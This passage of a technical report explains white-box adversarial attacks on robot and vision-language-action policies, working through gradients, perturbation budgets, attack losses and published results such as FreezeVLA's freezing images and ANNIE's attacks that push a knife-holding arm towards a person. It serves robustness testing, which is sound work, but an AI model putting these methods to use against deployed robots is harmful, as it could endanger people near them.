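# White-box attacks on embodied AI: testing robots and simulated agents with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Carlini-Wagner

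## What white-box access to a robot's policy means

A white-box attack on embodied AI uses full knowledge of the neural network that controls a robot or simulated agent to make it fail. The attacker calculates from the network's parameters how each value in the camera image (or other input) affects the next action, then changes the input slightly to make that action worse. Four such methods recur in the literature: the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), a self-adjusting version of PGD called APGD, and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All four began as attacks on image classifiers. Developers also run them before release to find out how easily their own robots can be made to fail.

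*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes embodied AI as the attempt to build autonomous agents that perceive, reason, plan and interact with the physical world. Examples include robot arms, humanoids and self-driving cars. This report also counts agents that exist only in a simulator, because many robots learn in simulation first. For instance, NVIDIA's open-source framework Isaac Lab lets researchers train thousands of simulated robots in parallel (Docca, *Practice Makes Precise*, 2026).

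### From observation to action

Such an agent's policy is the trained network that maps its observations to its next actions. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) represents a policy as a function π from states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The parameters θ, which are the network's weights, determine the function. The robot carries out the action, which changes the scene and so the next observation. This cycle is called the closed loop, and a rollout is one complete run through a task, from the start to success, failure or the time limit.

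Three kinds of policy matter for the attacks. The first is trained by reinforcement learning, in which the training algorithm runs the agent many times and adjusts θ to increase the reward collected over time. The game-playing agents that Huang and colleagues attacked are small examples. Each agent's network takes the last four frames of an Atari game, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and returns a score or probability for each possible move. Its input is 28,224 numbers between 0 and 1. A walking robot can use the same arrangement, with joint angles in place of pixels and motor commands in place of joystick moves.

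Diffusion and flow policies usually learn from demonstrations, often recorded while a person operates the robot by remote control. They start from random noise and turn it into a plausible sequence of movements over a few steps. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the flow version. Training blends a demonstrated sequence A with random noise z to get (1 − τ)z + τA, where τ is between 0 and 1, and teaches the network to predict A − z, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, the policy starts from fresh noise and follows the direction it predicts in four steps, with the camera images and the robot's state as context. The output is an action chunk, a sequence of several future actions. On LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot-arm tasks on which researchers have tested many attacks, the ScaleVLA policy outputs 16 actions and the robot executes eight of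 them before the policy receives a new image, so one corrupted image can affect eight movements.

A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Its developers start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text, and fine-tune it on robot data. π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, is also a flow policy, because it joins a vision-language model to a smaller "action expert" that uses flow matching. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes this design and a household robot policy built on it. Other VLAs, such as OpenVLA, write actions as tokens, discrete symbols like the word fragments that a language model produces. A newer family, world-action models, also uses learned predictions of how the scene will change. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang,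 Rao and colleagues, 2026) treats these models as alternatives to VLAs for the same tasks. An attacker who has the parameters can approach both kinds of model in the same way.

### The loss and the input gradient

Developers train each of these networks using a loss, a single number that measures how wrong an output is. For a flow policy, the loss is the squared distance between the predicted direction and the true one. For a policy that chooses among discrete moves, it can be the cross-entropy, which is low when the network puts high probability on the right move. Training computes how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and computes how the loss changes when each *input* value changes slightly. These rates of change, one per input value, make up the input gradient, written ∇ₓJ(θ, x,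 y) for a loss J, parameters θ, an input x and a reference output y.

As a toy example, suppose a small vehicle has two light sensors with readings x₁ (left) and x₂ (right), and steers towards the brighter side. Its network first computes h = x₁ − x₂ and then the steering command a = 4h. If the correct command is 1, the loss is (a − 1)². With x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3, the network computes h = 0.2 and a = 0.8, so the loss is 0.04.

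Backpropagation works from the loss back to the sensors, multiplying rates of change. The loss changes with a at a rate of 2(0.8 − 1) = −0.4. Since a changes four times as fast as h, the loss changes with h at a rate of 4 × (−0.4) = −1.6. h rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the input gradient is (−1.6, +1.6). Darkening the left sensor and brightening the right one will both make the steering worse, at the same rate. If an attacker shifts each reading by 0.01 in those directions, the gradient predicts that the loss will rise by 0.032. It actually rises by 0.0384, because the gradient is exact only at the starting point. This error is one reason some attacks take many small steps.

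A real policy has billions of parameters where the toy has three, but the procedure is the same. The software runs the policy forwards once, storing the intermediate values, and then backwards once, which gives the rates for all 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent together. Standard machine-learning software already does nearly all of this work during training, so the attacker has to do little more than request the gradient with respect to the inputs instead of the parameters.

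### Adversarial examples and two measures of size

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a network give a wrong output. Researchers first studied such inputs on image classifiers. Huang and colleagues applied the idea to policies trained by reinforcement learning and found that small changes to the game frames lowered the agents' scores.

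If the original input is x, the altered one is x + δ, where δ is the perturbation. Two norms are common measures of its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one component of the input, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, √(Σδᵢ²).

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms can rank the same two perturbations in opposite orders. Shifting each of the Atari agent's 28,224 inputs by 0.01, a change nobody would see on most screens, gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.01 and an ℓ2 norm of 0.01 × √28,224 = 1.68. Changing only one pixel in one frame from black to white gives a value of 1 under both norms. The single-pixel change is therefore a hundred times larger than the uniform shift under ℓ∞, but smaller under ℓ2. A claim that a policy "withstands perturbations of size 0.01" can't be interpreted without knowing the norm and the scale of the pixel values.

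### What each level of access lets an attacker compute

*Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts attackers into three groups by what they know. A white-box attacker has full access to the system's architecture, parameters and programming interfaces. The survey names FGSM, PGD, APGD and Carlini-Wagner as the classic white-box attacks. A gray-box attacker has partial access, typically through high-level interfaces. A black-box attacker knows nothing of the internals and can only send inputs and observe the outputs. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three terms but defines them slightly differently. Its gray-box attacker may know the architecture, the robot's skill interfaces or part of its state.

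An attacker who has the policy's architecture and parameters can run a private copy of it, feed it any input, choose any loss and compute the exact gradient of that loss with respect to the input. The attacker can repeat this as often as the attack requires, without going near the robot.

A black-box attacker who can read the policy's numerical outputs can only estimate that gradient. The simplest method is to change one input value, query the policy again and measure the difference. For the Atari agent, estimating the gradient at a single frame this way takes 28,224 queries beyond the first. The policy of Larchenko and colleagues takes images from three cameras at 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it requires 451,584 additional queries. An attack with many steps needs a new gradient at each one. More sophisticated methods use fewer queries but are less accurate. An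 attacker who sees only the robot's movements has an even harder task, because a physical scene does not return to exactly the same state between queries.

The effect of partial knowledge is harder to assess because it depends on which part is known. In the toy vehicle, someone who knows the architecture but not the parameters knows that some number multiplies h, but not that the number is 4, so they can't calculate the gradient. Knowing the parameters of one component can help much more. Li and colleagues point out that many systems share the same image encoders, such as CLIP and SigLIP, which turn pixels into features for the rest of the model. π0.5 contains a SigLIP encoder. Someone who has an identical copy of a policy's encoder can calculate exactly how the pixels change its features, but can't see how the policy turns those features into movements.

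The labels describe what an attacker knows, but don't specify what the attacker can physically reach. Li and colleagues tabulate 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception, of which 20 are white-box. Eight of those 20 are physical attacks, which work through objects or light in the scene. Others assume control of the digital image, and one intercepts the camera data before the operating system processes it. Liu and colleagues treat an intruder in the robot's network or software as a separate category, the system-level adversary, and list physical proximity as a further dimension. Having the weights lets an attacker compute a perturbation but not write it into the camera feed, so a white-box result on digital images shows what happens if the attacker can do both.

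"White-box" is also used more loosely. Liu and colleagues apply it to anyone with access to weights, gradients, training data or internal representations, though training data and internal representations do not by themselves yield an input gradient. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) use it for an opponent in a football game that reads the target agent's internal activations while both play and learns by trial and error, without any gradient through the target. FGSM and related attacks need white-box access in the stricter sense, which means access to enough of the policy's architecture and parameters to compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the policy's input.

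### Why a simulator does not supply the weights

In defining white-box attacks, Xing and colleagues write that full access is common in open-source embodied AI systems "or simulators". Read quickly, this suggests that anyone who has downloaded the simulator is a white-box attacker. Huang and colleagues drew the line elsewhere. One of their attackers has the training environment, the training algorithm, its settings and the network architecture, and lacks only the random starting values from which the target's training began. They class this attacker as black-box. (By the wording of Liu and colleagues, the same attacker would be gray-box, because the architecture is known.)

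Huang and colleagues have the better rule for gradient attacks, as the toy vehicle shows. A simulator supplies the sensor readings, the motion that follows a steering command and perhaps a score for good driving. It does not supply the 4, which is the rate at which the action changes with the image. Even a simulator with differentiable physics gives only the rate at which the next scene changes with the action.

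An attacker who lacks the policy's weights cannot recover them by repeating the training. In reinforcement learning, the agent gathers its own training data, so different starting values lead it through different states and actions, and two policies for the same task may rely on different features of the image. Training in the simulator gives the attacker a substitute policy for the same task, and the attacker can compute that policy's gradients exactly. Experiments must measure how often a perturbation computed on the substitute also works on the target.

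The sentence in the 2025 survey is right in one common case, where the simulator's repository also holds the trained agent. The household robots of Larchenko and colleagues run in a simulator, OmniGibson, and the team has published its code and its final checkpoint, the file of trained parameters. The checkpoint allows outsiders to do white-box work on that policy. Readers of someone else's robustness test can therefore check whether the testers loaded the target's own parameters.

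### Who holds the weights in late 2026

Whoever trained the policy has its weights and can share them with an outside auditor or publish them for everyone. If the policy runs on the robot's own computer, someone who obtains the machine and defeats its protections can also copy the weights. Once they work out the architecture and how the software prepares the images, they can compute the same gradients as the developer. The largest policies may need more hardware than a robot carries. The 552-billion-parameter policy of Yu and colleagues runs on four data-centre GPUs, and the robot's program only sends observations and receives action chunks, so stealing the robot would not yield the policy.

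Researchers commonly work with models whose weights are public. Larchenko and colleagues note that π0.5, whose code and weights were released in September 2025, was still a widely used starting point in November 2026. In July 2026, Wang and colleagues chose six systems to evaluate, requiring each to have a publicly available checkpoint. NVIDIA offers its GR00T 1.7 model through LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library. Physical Intelligence provides a version of the older π0 already fine-tuned for LIBERO.

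| Policy | Kind | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | VLA with a flow-matching action expert | Yes, including a LIBERO version |
| π0.5 | VLA with a flow-matching action expert | Yes, since September 2025 |
| GR00T N1.7 | VLA with a separate action module | Yes |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | VLA | Yes |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | VLA | Yes |
| FastWAM | World-action model | Yes |
| Cosmos Policy | World-action model | Yes |
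| GR00T 2 | World-action model | Planned for December 2026 |

GR00T 2 was the newest of these at the start of December 2026. NVIDIA introduced it as an open model on 9 November, and *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet Huxiu, reported that the weights and code would follow in December. NVIDIA again presented it as open on 1 December. Some well-known systems are missing from the table. Wang and colleagues left out DreamZero because they found no public checkpoint that would run. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's robot model in July, and that model is separate from the company's range of open models.

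The six systems compared by Wang and colleagues are workable test subjects because they complete between 96.5% and 98.1% of LIBERO tasks on average without any attack, which makes a jump in failures under attack easy to see. Running a public checkpoint correctly can also be difficult. Wang and colleagues rated only three of their six set-ups (π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and FastWAM) as faithful to the official evaluation procedure, and a tester who feeds a policy wrongly scaled images may mistake the resulting failures for fragility.

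"Public weights" can also cover only part of a system. The version of π0.5 in LeRobot has only the flow-matching part. Hugging Face's *π₀.₅ (Pi05) (LeRobot)* lists subtask prediction and action tokenization among the components that Physical Intelligence did not release. Gradients computed through the released part are exact for that part, but they may not match those of a robot that also runs the missing components. Fine-tuning creates a similar problem. If a company fine-tunes π0.5 on its own data, its parameters will differ from the public ones, so an outsider with the public file knows the architecture and the starting point but not the policy on the robot.

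### The defender's advantage and its limits

Casper and colleagues argue that better white-box attack methods help the people debugging a model more than the people trying to break it, because a model's creators will generally have white-box access and its attackers generally will not. Publishing other kinds of attack methods usually helps both groups.

Their experiments support the idea that access to a policy's internals is useful. They trained adversaries against 20 target agents in a simulated football game. The adversaries that could read a target's internal activations played as well after 5 million steps of training as the black-box ones did after 50 million. With this access, a developer with a fixed amount of compute would find weaknesses sooner. These adversaries used activations but not gradients, so the tenfold figure does not carry over to FGSM or PGD. If anything, the case for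 access to gradients is stronger, because estimating them through queries can take hundreds of thousands of queries.

The argument assumes that attackers don't have the weights. Casper and colleagues note that designers may open-source the target, sometimes because a component's licence requires it. This could be seen as a special case in 2022, but it is now normal among the robot policies researchers use most. If someone deploys π0.5 exactly as released, any outsider can compute the same gradients as the deployer, and no later update removes the copies already downloaded.

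A developer who publishes a policy's weights can still test the policy before release and change it afterwards, by retraining it or fine-tuning a private version. Perturbations that an attacker computes on the public weights may then fail against the changed policy. Attackers face the same uncertainty if the weights were secret from the start. However, Huang and colleagues found that perturbations computed on one policy often harmed another policy trained for the same task. Secrecy therefore makes an attack harder and less reliable, but falls well short of ruling it out.

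Defenders can lack white-box access too, because robot builders increasingly rely on models whose weights they don't hold. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest of 100 simulated household tasks, Larchenko and colleagues handed 14 tasks to an agent that runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because it did far better on them than their own policy (an average score of 0.639 out of 1, against 0.108). They can backpropagate through their own policy but not through Astra, whose weights OpenAI has not published. For those 14 tasks, OpenAI has the defender's advantage of white-box access, and the people who built the robot's controller can only run black-box tests on their own system.

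## Choosing the goal, the budget and the loss

All four attack methods search for an input that raises or lowers a loss, which the tester must supply. The tester must first decide which part of the policy's input may change, how far it may change, and what the robot must do for the attack to count as a success. A poor choice can make a fragile policy look safe, because the search may settle on errors that barely change the robot's motion.

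### Which input may change, and by how much

Some policies take a state vector, a list of joint angles, velocities and similar readings. These readings have different units, so a single budget ε for the whole vector means little until the tester rescales them. For example, a change of 0.1 is almost six degrees for a joint angle in radians, but ten centimetres for a gripper opening in metres, which is wider than many grippers can open.

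For camera images, the usual choice is between changing every pixel slightly and changing a small region completely. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, give a formula for each, where o is an image with values between 0 and 1:

- Whole image: clip(o + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε
- Patch: (1 − M) ⊙ o + M ⊙ δ, with every value of δ between 0 and 1

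The clip operation moves any value outside the range to the nearest end of the range. M is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 outside it, and ⊙ multiplies value by value. In the patch formula, δ replaces the original pixels, and the budget limits the patch's area rather than how far the new colours are from the old ones.

The two budgets allow very different amounts of change. With ε = 4/255, each colour value can change by up to 4 of the 255 steps in a digital image, which is hard to see. Over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ℓ2 norm of this perturbation is at most 6.1. A patch that covers 5% of the same image is about 50 by 50 pixels, is easy to see, and can change the image by an ℓ2 norm of up to 87. The failure rate under one budget is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate under the other.

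Even within one kind of budget, testing only one value of ε can make a vulnerable policy look robust. In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to make a VLA called SpatialVLA stop moving, using whole-image perturbations of five sizes. The attack almost never worked at 1/255, but it worked on a majority of images at 4/255 and on more than 95% at 8/255 and 16/255.

The budget should also specify what the attacker can do while the robot runs. An attacker who can compute a new perturbation for every frame is much stronger than one who must prepare a single patch in advance. Even an attacker with the weights may not know what the user will ask the robot to do.

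### A ladder of goals

Attacks on robots differ in how much control they demand:

| Goal | The attack succeeds if | How a loss can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong action | The policy's action differs from the right one | Increase the distance from the right action |
| A chosen action | The policy outputs a movement picked beforehand | Decrease the distance to that movement |
| A chosen trajectory | The arm follows a path picked beforehand | Decrease the distance to a separate target at each step |
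| A chosen task | The robot completes a task the user did not request | Decrease the distance to the actions that task needs |
| A breach of a safety limit | The robot gets too close, moves too fast or hits something | Translate the limit into target actions first |

The first goal is untargeted and the next three are targeted. Breaching a safety limit can be either, since an untargeted attack that makes a robot move at random might also cause it to hit someone.

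The distance measure has to suit the policy's output. Ye and colleagues reuse the training loss for token policies (cross-entropy) and flow policies (squared error between directions), with the attacker's target in place of the right answer. For other continuous action chunks, they use squared error between the actions. An untargeted attack needs a reference action to move away from. This can be the action in a recorded demonstration or the policy's own output on the clean image. The second option needs no labelled data.

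Testers often report the task failure rate whatever the attack's goal, which can hide a failed attack. Ye and colleagues, who try to redirect a robot to another task, count a success only if the robot completes the attacker's task while still receiving the user's instruction. If the arm drops the object halfway, the user's task fails, but so does the attack. *SABER* (2026), a black-box attack framework, trains a separate attacking agent for each of three objectives. It measures lengthened action sequences separately from violated constraints because slowing a robot is a different result from making it unsafe.

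### When a misclassification barely moves the arm

The simplest untargeted loss, taken from image classification, is the cross-entropy of the correct label, which the attack raises. If a classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the attack has worked, and any other wrong label would have counted equally. Robot actions have an order and a size, and the classification loss ignores both.

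*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch et al., 2024) describes a model that predicts seven values at each step: three changes in position, three in rotation, and the gripper state. Because it is built on a language model, it outputs each value as a token that stands for one of 256 equal bins. The bins cover the range from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the actions in the training data, so that a few extreme movements do not widen them. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy, which treats the bins as 256 unrelated labels.

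Each normalised value runs from −1 to 1, so each of the 256 bins is about 0.0078 wide. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the width as about 0.007 and points out that a shift to the next bin has almost no physical effect. How far the arm moves depends on its controller. An example configuration in robosuite, an open-source robot simulator, turns a command of ±1 into a movement of ±0.05 metres. If OpenVLA's range matched that controller's, an error of one bin would move the gripper by about 0.4 millimetres.

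Suppose the correct forward movement falls in bin 100 of 256, and the policy gives that bin a probability of 0.6 and bin 101 the remaining 0.4. An attack then lowers the probability of bin 100 to 0.1. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability, rises from 0.51 to 2.30, and the policy now "misclassifies" the image. But the loss is 2.30 wherever the other 0.9 goes. The action changes by 0.0078 if it goes to bin 101, and by 1.22, or about six centimetres with the controller above, if it goes to bin 256. The attack is more likely to find the smaller change, because bin 101 is already the policy's second choice.

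A steady error of 0.4 millimetres per step would add up to four centimetres after 100 steps, but in the closed loop the policy can often see and correct such a slow drift. Measures of OpenVLA's accuracy can also allow for small errors. *Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (2026) reports one score that accepts any prediction within five bins of the recorded action. An attack that shifted predictions by only one bin would leave that score almost unchanged.

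### Three losses that account for movement

Wang, Han and colleagues designed three losses for this setting. One of them, the untargeted action discrepancy attack (UADA), pushes each chosen value towards whichever end of its range is further from the correct action. If the correct action is bin 100 of 256, UADA pushes the value towards bin 256.

The policy normally executes the bin with the highest probability, and this choice jumps from bin to bin, so it gives no useful gradient. UADA replaces it with a "soft" action, the average of all the bins weighted by their probabilities:

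y_soft = Σ p_b · (b/256)

Here p_b is the probability of bin b. The attack minimises (y_soft − y_adv)², where y_adv is the far end of the range, and adds this up over the attacked values. In the example above, y_adv is 1:

| | Before the attack | 0.9 moves to bin 101 | 0.9 moves to bin 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (the attack raises it) | 0.51 | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| UADA loss (the attack lowers it) | 0.369 | 0.367 | 0.004 |
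| Change in the executed action | 0 | 0.008 | 1.22 |

The UADA loss barely falls when an attack moves the action to the next bin. It can also fall without changing the executed action, because it depends on the average of the bins, weighted by the policy's probabilities. If the policy gave bin 100 a probability of 0.55 and bin 256 the remaining 0.45, the loss would fall from 0.369 to 0.112, but the robot would still execute bin 100. Testers should therefore check the executed actions as well as the loss.

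The untargeted position-aware attack (UPA) treats the three position changes as one arrow in space. If y is the right movement and y′ is the movement under attack, it minimises

α · cos(y′, y) + β / ‖y′ − y‖₂

The cosine is 1 when the two movements point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The second term shrinks as the movements get further apart. Wang, Han and colleagues chose α = 0.8 and β = 0.2 after trying four pairs of weights. If the right movement is 0.3 forwards, moving 0.6 forwards gives a loss of 1.47, moving 0.3 sideways gives 0.47, and moving 0.3 backwards gives −0.47. Because UPA minimises this loss, it favours a reversal over an overshoot, even though the overshoot may also ruin a grasp.

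Their targeted manipulation attack (TMA) uses cross-entropy again, but lowers it for a bin the attacker has chosen. Cross-entropy suits this purpose better because the attacker now wants one specific bin. It still treats a near miss and a distant one alike if both leave the same probability on the target bin.

### What the patches did to OpenVLA

Wang, Han and colleagues tested the losses with patches that covered 5% of the image, placed where they would not cover the robot or the objects. They optimised each patch over many demonstration images, rotating and shearing it at random so that it would tolerate changes of viewpoint, and then used the same patch throughout each rollout. They attacked four versions of OpenVLA, each fine-tuned on one group of LIBERO tasks (Spatial, Object, Goal or Long), and ran each version on ten tasks, 50 times per task.

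One set of patches was made with simulated images and the version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long. The other was made with the general OpenVLA model and BridgeData V2, a collection of 60,096 real robot trajectories. The paper calls the second set "physical", but the main tests of both sets were in simulation.

The baselines were clean images, a patch of random noise, and UMA, the classification loss from the previous example. The table gives task failure rates for attacks on all three position values. TMA's target here was zero, meaning no change in position.

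| Attack | Simulated-image patch on the Long model | Simulated-image patch, average of four models | BridgeData patch, average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Random noise | 48.4% | 28.3% | 28.3% |
| UMA (classification loss) | 100% | 99.5% | 78.8% |
| UADA | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| UPA | 96.8% | 89.7% | 70.7% |
| TMA (target zero) | 100% | 100% | 86.6% |

Only the first column is strictly white-box, because there the attackers computed the patch on the same model they attacked. The other two columns also measure how well the patches transfer to related models. The Long model already failed 46.3% of its tasks without any attack, so its 100% failure rate under attack is an increase of only 53.7 percentage points.

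The results only partly support the case against the classification loss. In the white-box test, UMA did as much damage as UADA. The feared one-bin error did not occur, as shown by the paper's normalised action discrepancy, which expresses each action error as a share of the largest possible error. When UMA attacked the first action value alone, the discrepancy averaged 14.1%. The largest possible error always covers at least half the range, so this average is at least 18 bins, though some of it may be the policy's ordinary error. UADA reached 21.0%, which by the same calculation is a minimum of nearly 27 bins.

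A freely coloured patch may overwhelm the policy regardless of the loss used to optimise it. The choice of loss mattered more when the attackers had computed the patch on another model and other images, where UADA beat UMA by 21 percentage points. UPA did worse than the plain classification loss in all three columns, so including geometry in the loss does not guarantee a stronger attack.

The UADA patches were much less effective against LLaRA, a VLA with a different design. The paper's 2025 supplement reports failure rates 5 to 15 percentage points higher than without a patch, at four levels of difficulty.

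### How well the targeted attack hit its target

The task failure rates for TMA do not show whether the robot did what the attacker chose. When the target was zero for a single action value, patches made on simulated images caused average failure rates of 67.6% to 99.8%. The lowest rate was for rotation about the x-axis. Wang, Han and colleagues explain that many of the tasks, such as picking up a bowl, do not need this rotation. An attack can therefore suppress it completely while the robot still finishes its task, giving an attack success rate of 100% and a task failure rate of zero.

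The supplement reports a more direct test, which set the first action value's target to 0.5, −0.5, 1 and −1 in turn and measured the average distance between the target and the policy's output. With patches made on simulated images, this distance ranged from 0.049 to 0.132, or about 6 to 17 bins. The attack steered the value close to its target but rarely exactly onto it. It was less accurate for targets of 1 and −1, which also caused fewer task failures (74% to 78%, against 83% to 88% for 0.5 and −0.5). These results cover only single actions, so they do not show that the attacker could lead the arm along a chosen path, let alone through a chosen task.

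The real-robot test used a UR10e arm with one fixed webcam. Across 100 trials of tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, the average failure rate with a UADA patch was 43%. According to the supplement, the team tested only tasks that the policy had completed without the patch. The clean failure rate is therefore zero by selection, whereas the simulation figures include the policy's ordinary failures. A robot can fail at a task it has completed before, so repeated runs without the patch would show how much of the 43% is ordinary variation.

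### Freezing the robot whatever the instruction

In FreezeVLA, Wang, Li and colleagues choose a targeted goal that needs very little geometry. They look for an image that makes the policy output "stop", whatever the user asks for. The attacker has the model's weights and can change the camera image, but can't see or alter the instruction.

The loss is the negative log-probability of a token that produces inaction. For OpenVLA this is a "do nothing" token, and for SpatialVLA it is the token that ends an action sequence. Freezing the robot also has an advantage in the closed loop, because the camera's view stays nearly the same. An attack that moves the arm may change that view and make the perturbation less effective.

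The unknown instruction is the main difficulty. An image optimised for "put the bowl on the plate" may do nothing when the user says "turn on the stove". FreezeVLA therefore optimises one image against 20 instructions together, and makes those instructions harder as it goes:

1. A language model writes 20 instructions for the scene, or the attacker samples them from other datasets.
2. For each instruction, the gradient identifies the word with the most influence on the freezing loss. The attack tries a synonym and keeps it if the robot becomes less likely to freeze.
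3. After ten rounds of substitution, the attack adds up the image gradients for all 20 instructions and changes the image slightly to make freezing more likely.
4. It repeats the cycle 100 times, keeping every colour value within 4/255 of the original.

The substitutions often produce instructions that make little sense. For example, "Put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and eventually "put the bowl on the see cable car". This barely weakens the attack, because the phrases only need to be hard to freeze.

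The team tested each image with the task's original instruction and counted the share of images that caused consistent paralysis, averaged over four LIBERO groups:

| Attack, all with ε = 4/255 | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD with one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| 20 sampled instructions, no synonyms | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| 20 generated instructions, no synonyms | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
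| 20 generated instructions with synonyms | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from using many instructions. The synonym search adds 2 to 11 percentage points to the best version without it. A tester who used ordinary PGD with a single instruction would have measured OpenVLA's vulnerability at 17%, but a better loss reached 95% with the same budget.

The π0 figures need more caution because FreezeVLA describes π0 as producing continuous actions, as the flow version does, but also as ending its sequences with a token. A pure flow policy has no such token among its actions, so an attacker would need another loss, such as the squared size of the predicted movement. All of these results come from simulation benchmarks.

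Whether a frozen robot is dangerous depends on what it was doing. Wang, Li and colleagues mention a halted surgical procedure and a vehicle that stops suddenly, and note that people may mistake a frozen robot for one that has finished. A robot sorting cans can stop without hurting anyone, and some safety systems stop a robot whenever a person enters its workspace.

### Leaving a safe set

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ANNIE*, argue for this reason that task failure and stalling are poor measures of safety. They define a set of safe states and count an attack as successful only if the robot leaves it. Formally, the attacker looks for the smallest δ such that

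Φ(f(X + δ)) ∉ S_safe

where X is the sensor input, f is the policy, and Φ gives the state of the robot and its surroundings after the action. (The attack they actually run uses a fixed budget instead of searching for the smallest δ.) They take three limits from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work alongside people:

- **Distance.** The end of the arm must stay more than a set distance from any person while it holds a dangerous tool. The paper calls a breach "critical".
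- **Speed.** The arm and the objects it moves must stay below set speeds. A breach is "dangerous", as when a robot hands over hot tea too fast.
- **Contact.** The robot must not touch anything on a list of forbidden objects. A breach is "risky".

A limit like this gives no direct loss for a single frame, because the policy outputs a movement, and whether a knife ends up too close to someone depends on many later movements and on where the person is. ANNIE therefore uses a second network, the attack leader, to predict how the next action should change. This network takes as input the current camera images and the intended type of breach, and outputs a direction (up, down or unchanged) for each of four action values and an overall strength. Adding this change to the policy's normal action gives a target, and PGD alters the image until the policy's output approaches that target. The process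 repeats at the next frame.

Huang, Wang and colleagues tested the attack on two small policies, ACT and Baku, which have 10 to 100 million parameters. They used nine simulated tasks, three for each limit. For each task, they trained a separate leader on about 240 demonstrations and ran 20 test sequences.

The attack success rate averaged 66% on Baku and 50% on ACT, with individual tasks ranging from 10% to 100%. Averaging the task results in the paper's table by type of breach gives 72% for distance, 52% for speed and 50% for contact, but the paper's summary gives 52%, 67% and 50%. In a comparison of ways to choose the target, random directions succeeded 10% of the time, a fixed direction towards the person 30%, and the leader 50%.

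The task results also show why testers need to count task failures and safety breaches separately. When Baku was putting an apple on a plate, the attack made it break the speed limit in 70% of runs but changed the task success rate by only 20%. With ACT and a cup, the attack changed the success rate by 100% but caused a breach in only 20% of runs. A tester who recorded only task failures would have wrongly concluded that the attack on ACT was the more dangerous one.

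In one scenario, an adaptive version of the attack succeeded every time while perturbing only about one frame in three. It perturbed frames often at the start of a movement and rarely near its end.

The team also tested a real UR3 arm that held a knife and was instructed to cut an apple. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm turned towards a nearby person and approached them. The researchers had applied the attack to recorded sequences and replayed the resulting movements on the arm, so the policy was not reacting to new camera images as it moved. The test shows that the attacked policy can output dangerous movements, but not how often it would keep doing so in a closed loop. The leader also performed poorly on tasks outside its training, so testers using this method on a new task must first collect examples of the robot behaving dangerously.

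## One gradient step: FGSM

The fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once, then moves every input value by the full budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) derived the method from a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

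### From a linear score to an attack

Suppose a robot has four sensor readings x and computes a margin w·x. It goes if the margin is positive and stops otherwise. The weights are w = (2, −1, 0.5, −0.5) and every reading is 0.5, so the margin is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the robot goes.

An attacker who wants the robot to stop adds a perturbation δ, which changes the margin by Σ wᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can set each δᵢ independently to any value between −ε and ε. Each term wᵢδᵢ is lowest, at −ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ = −ε · sign(wᵢ). The absolute values of the weights sum to 4, so the margin falls by 4ε, and any budget above 0.5/4 = 0.125 flips the decision. With ε = 0.13, the readings become (0.37, 0.63, 0.37, 0.63) and the margin is −0.02. Random changes of the same size rarely work, because there are 16 ways to shift each of the four readings up or down by 0.13 and only this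 one stops the robot.

With only four inputs, the attack needs a fairly large change to each, but images have many more inputs. If n inputs have weights of average size m, the attack shifts the score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With an average weight size of 0.001 and an ε of 2/255, the score shifts by about 1.18, more than twice the margin in the toy example. If every weight had exactly that size, random shifts of 2/255 up or down would typically move the score by only 0.003, because most of them would cancel out.

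A policy network isn't linear, but close to the current input its loss is approximately linear:

J(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + δ · ∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)

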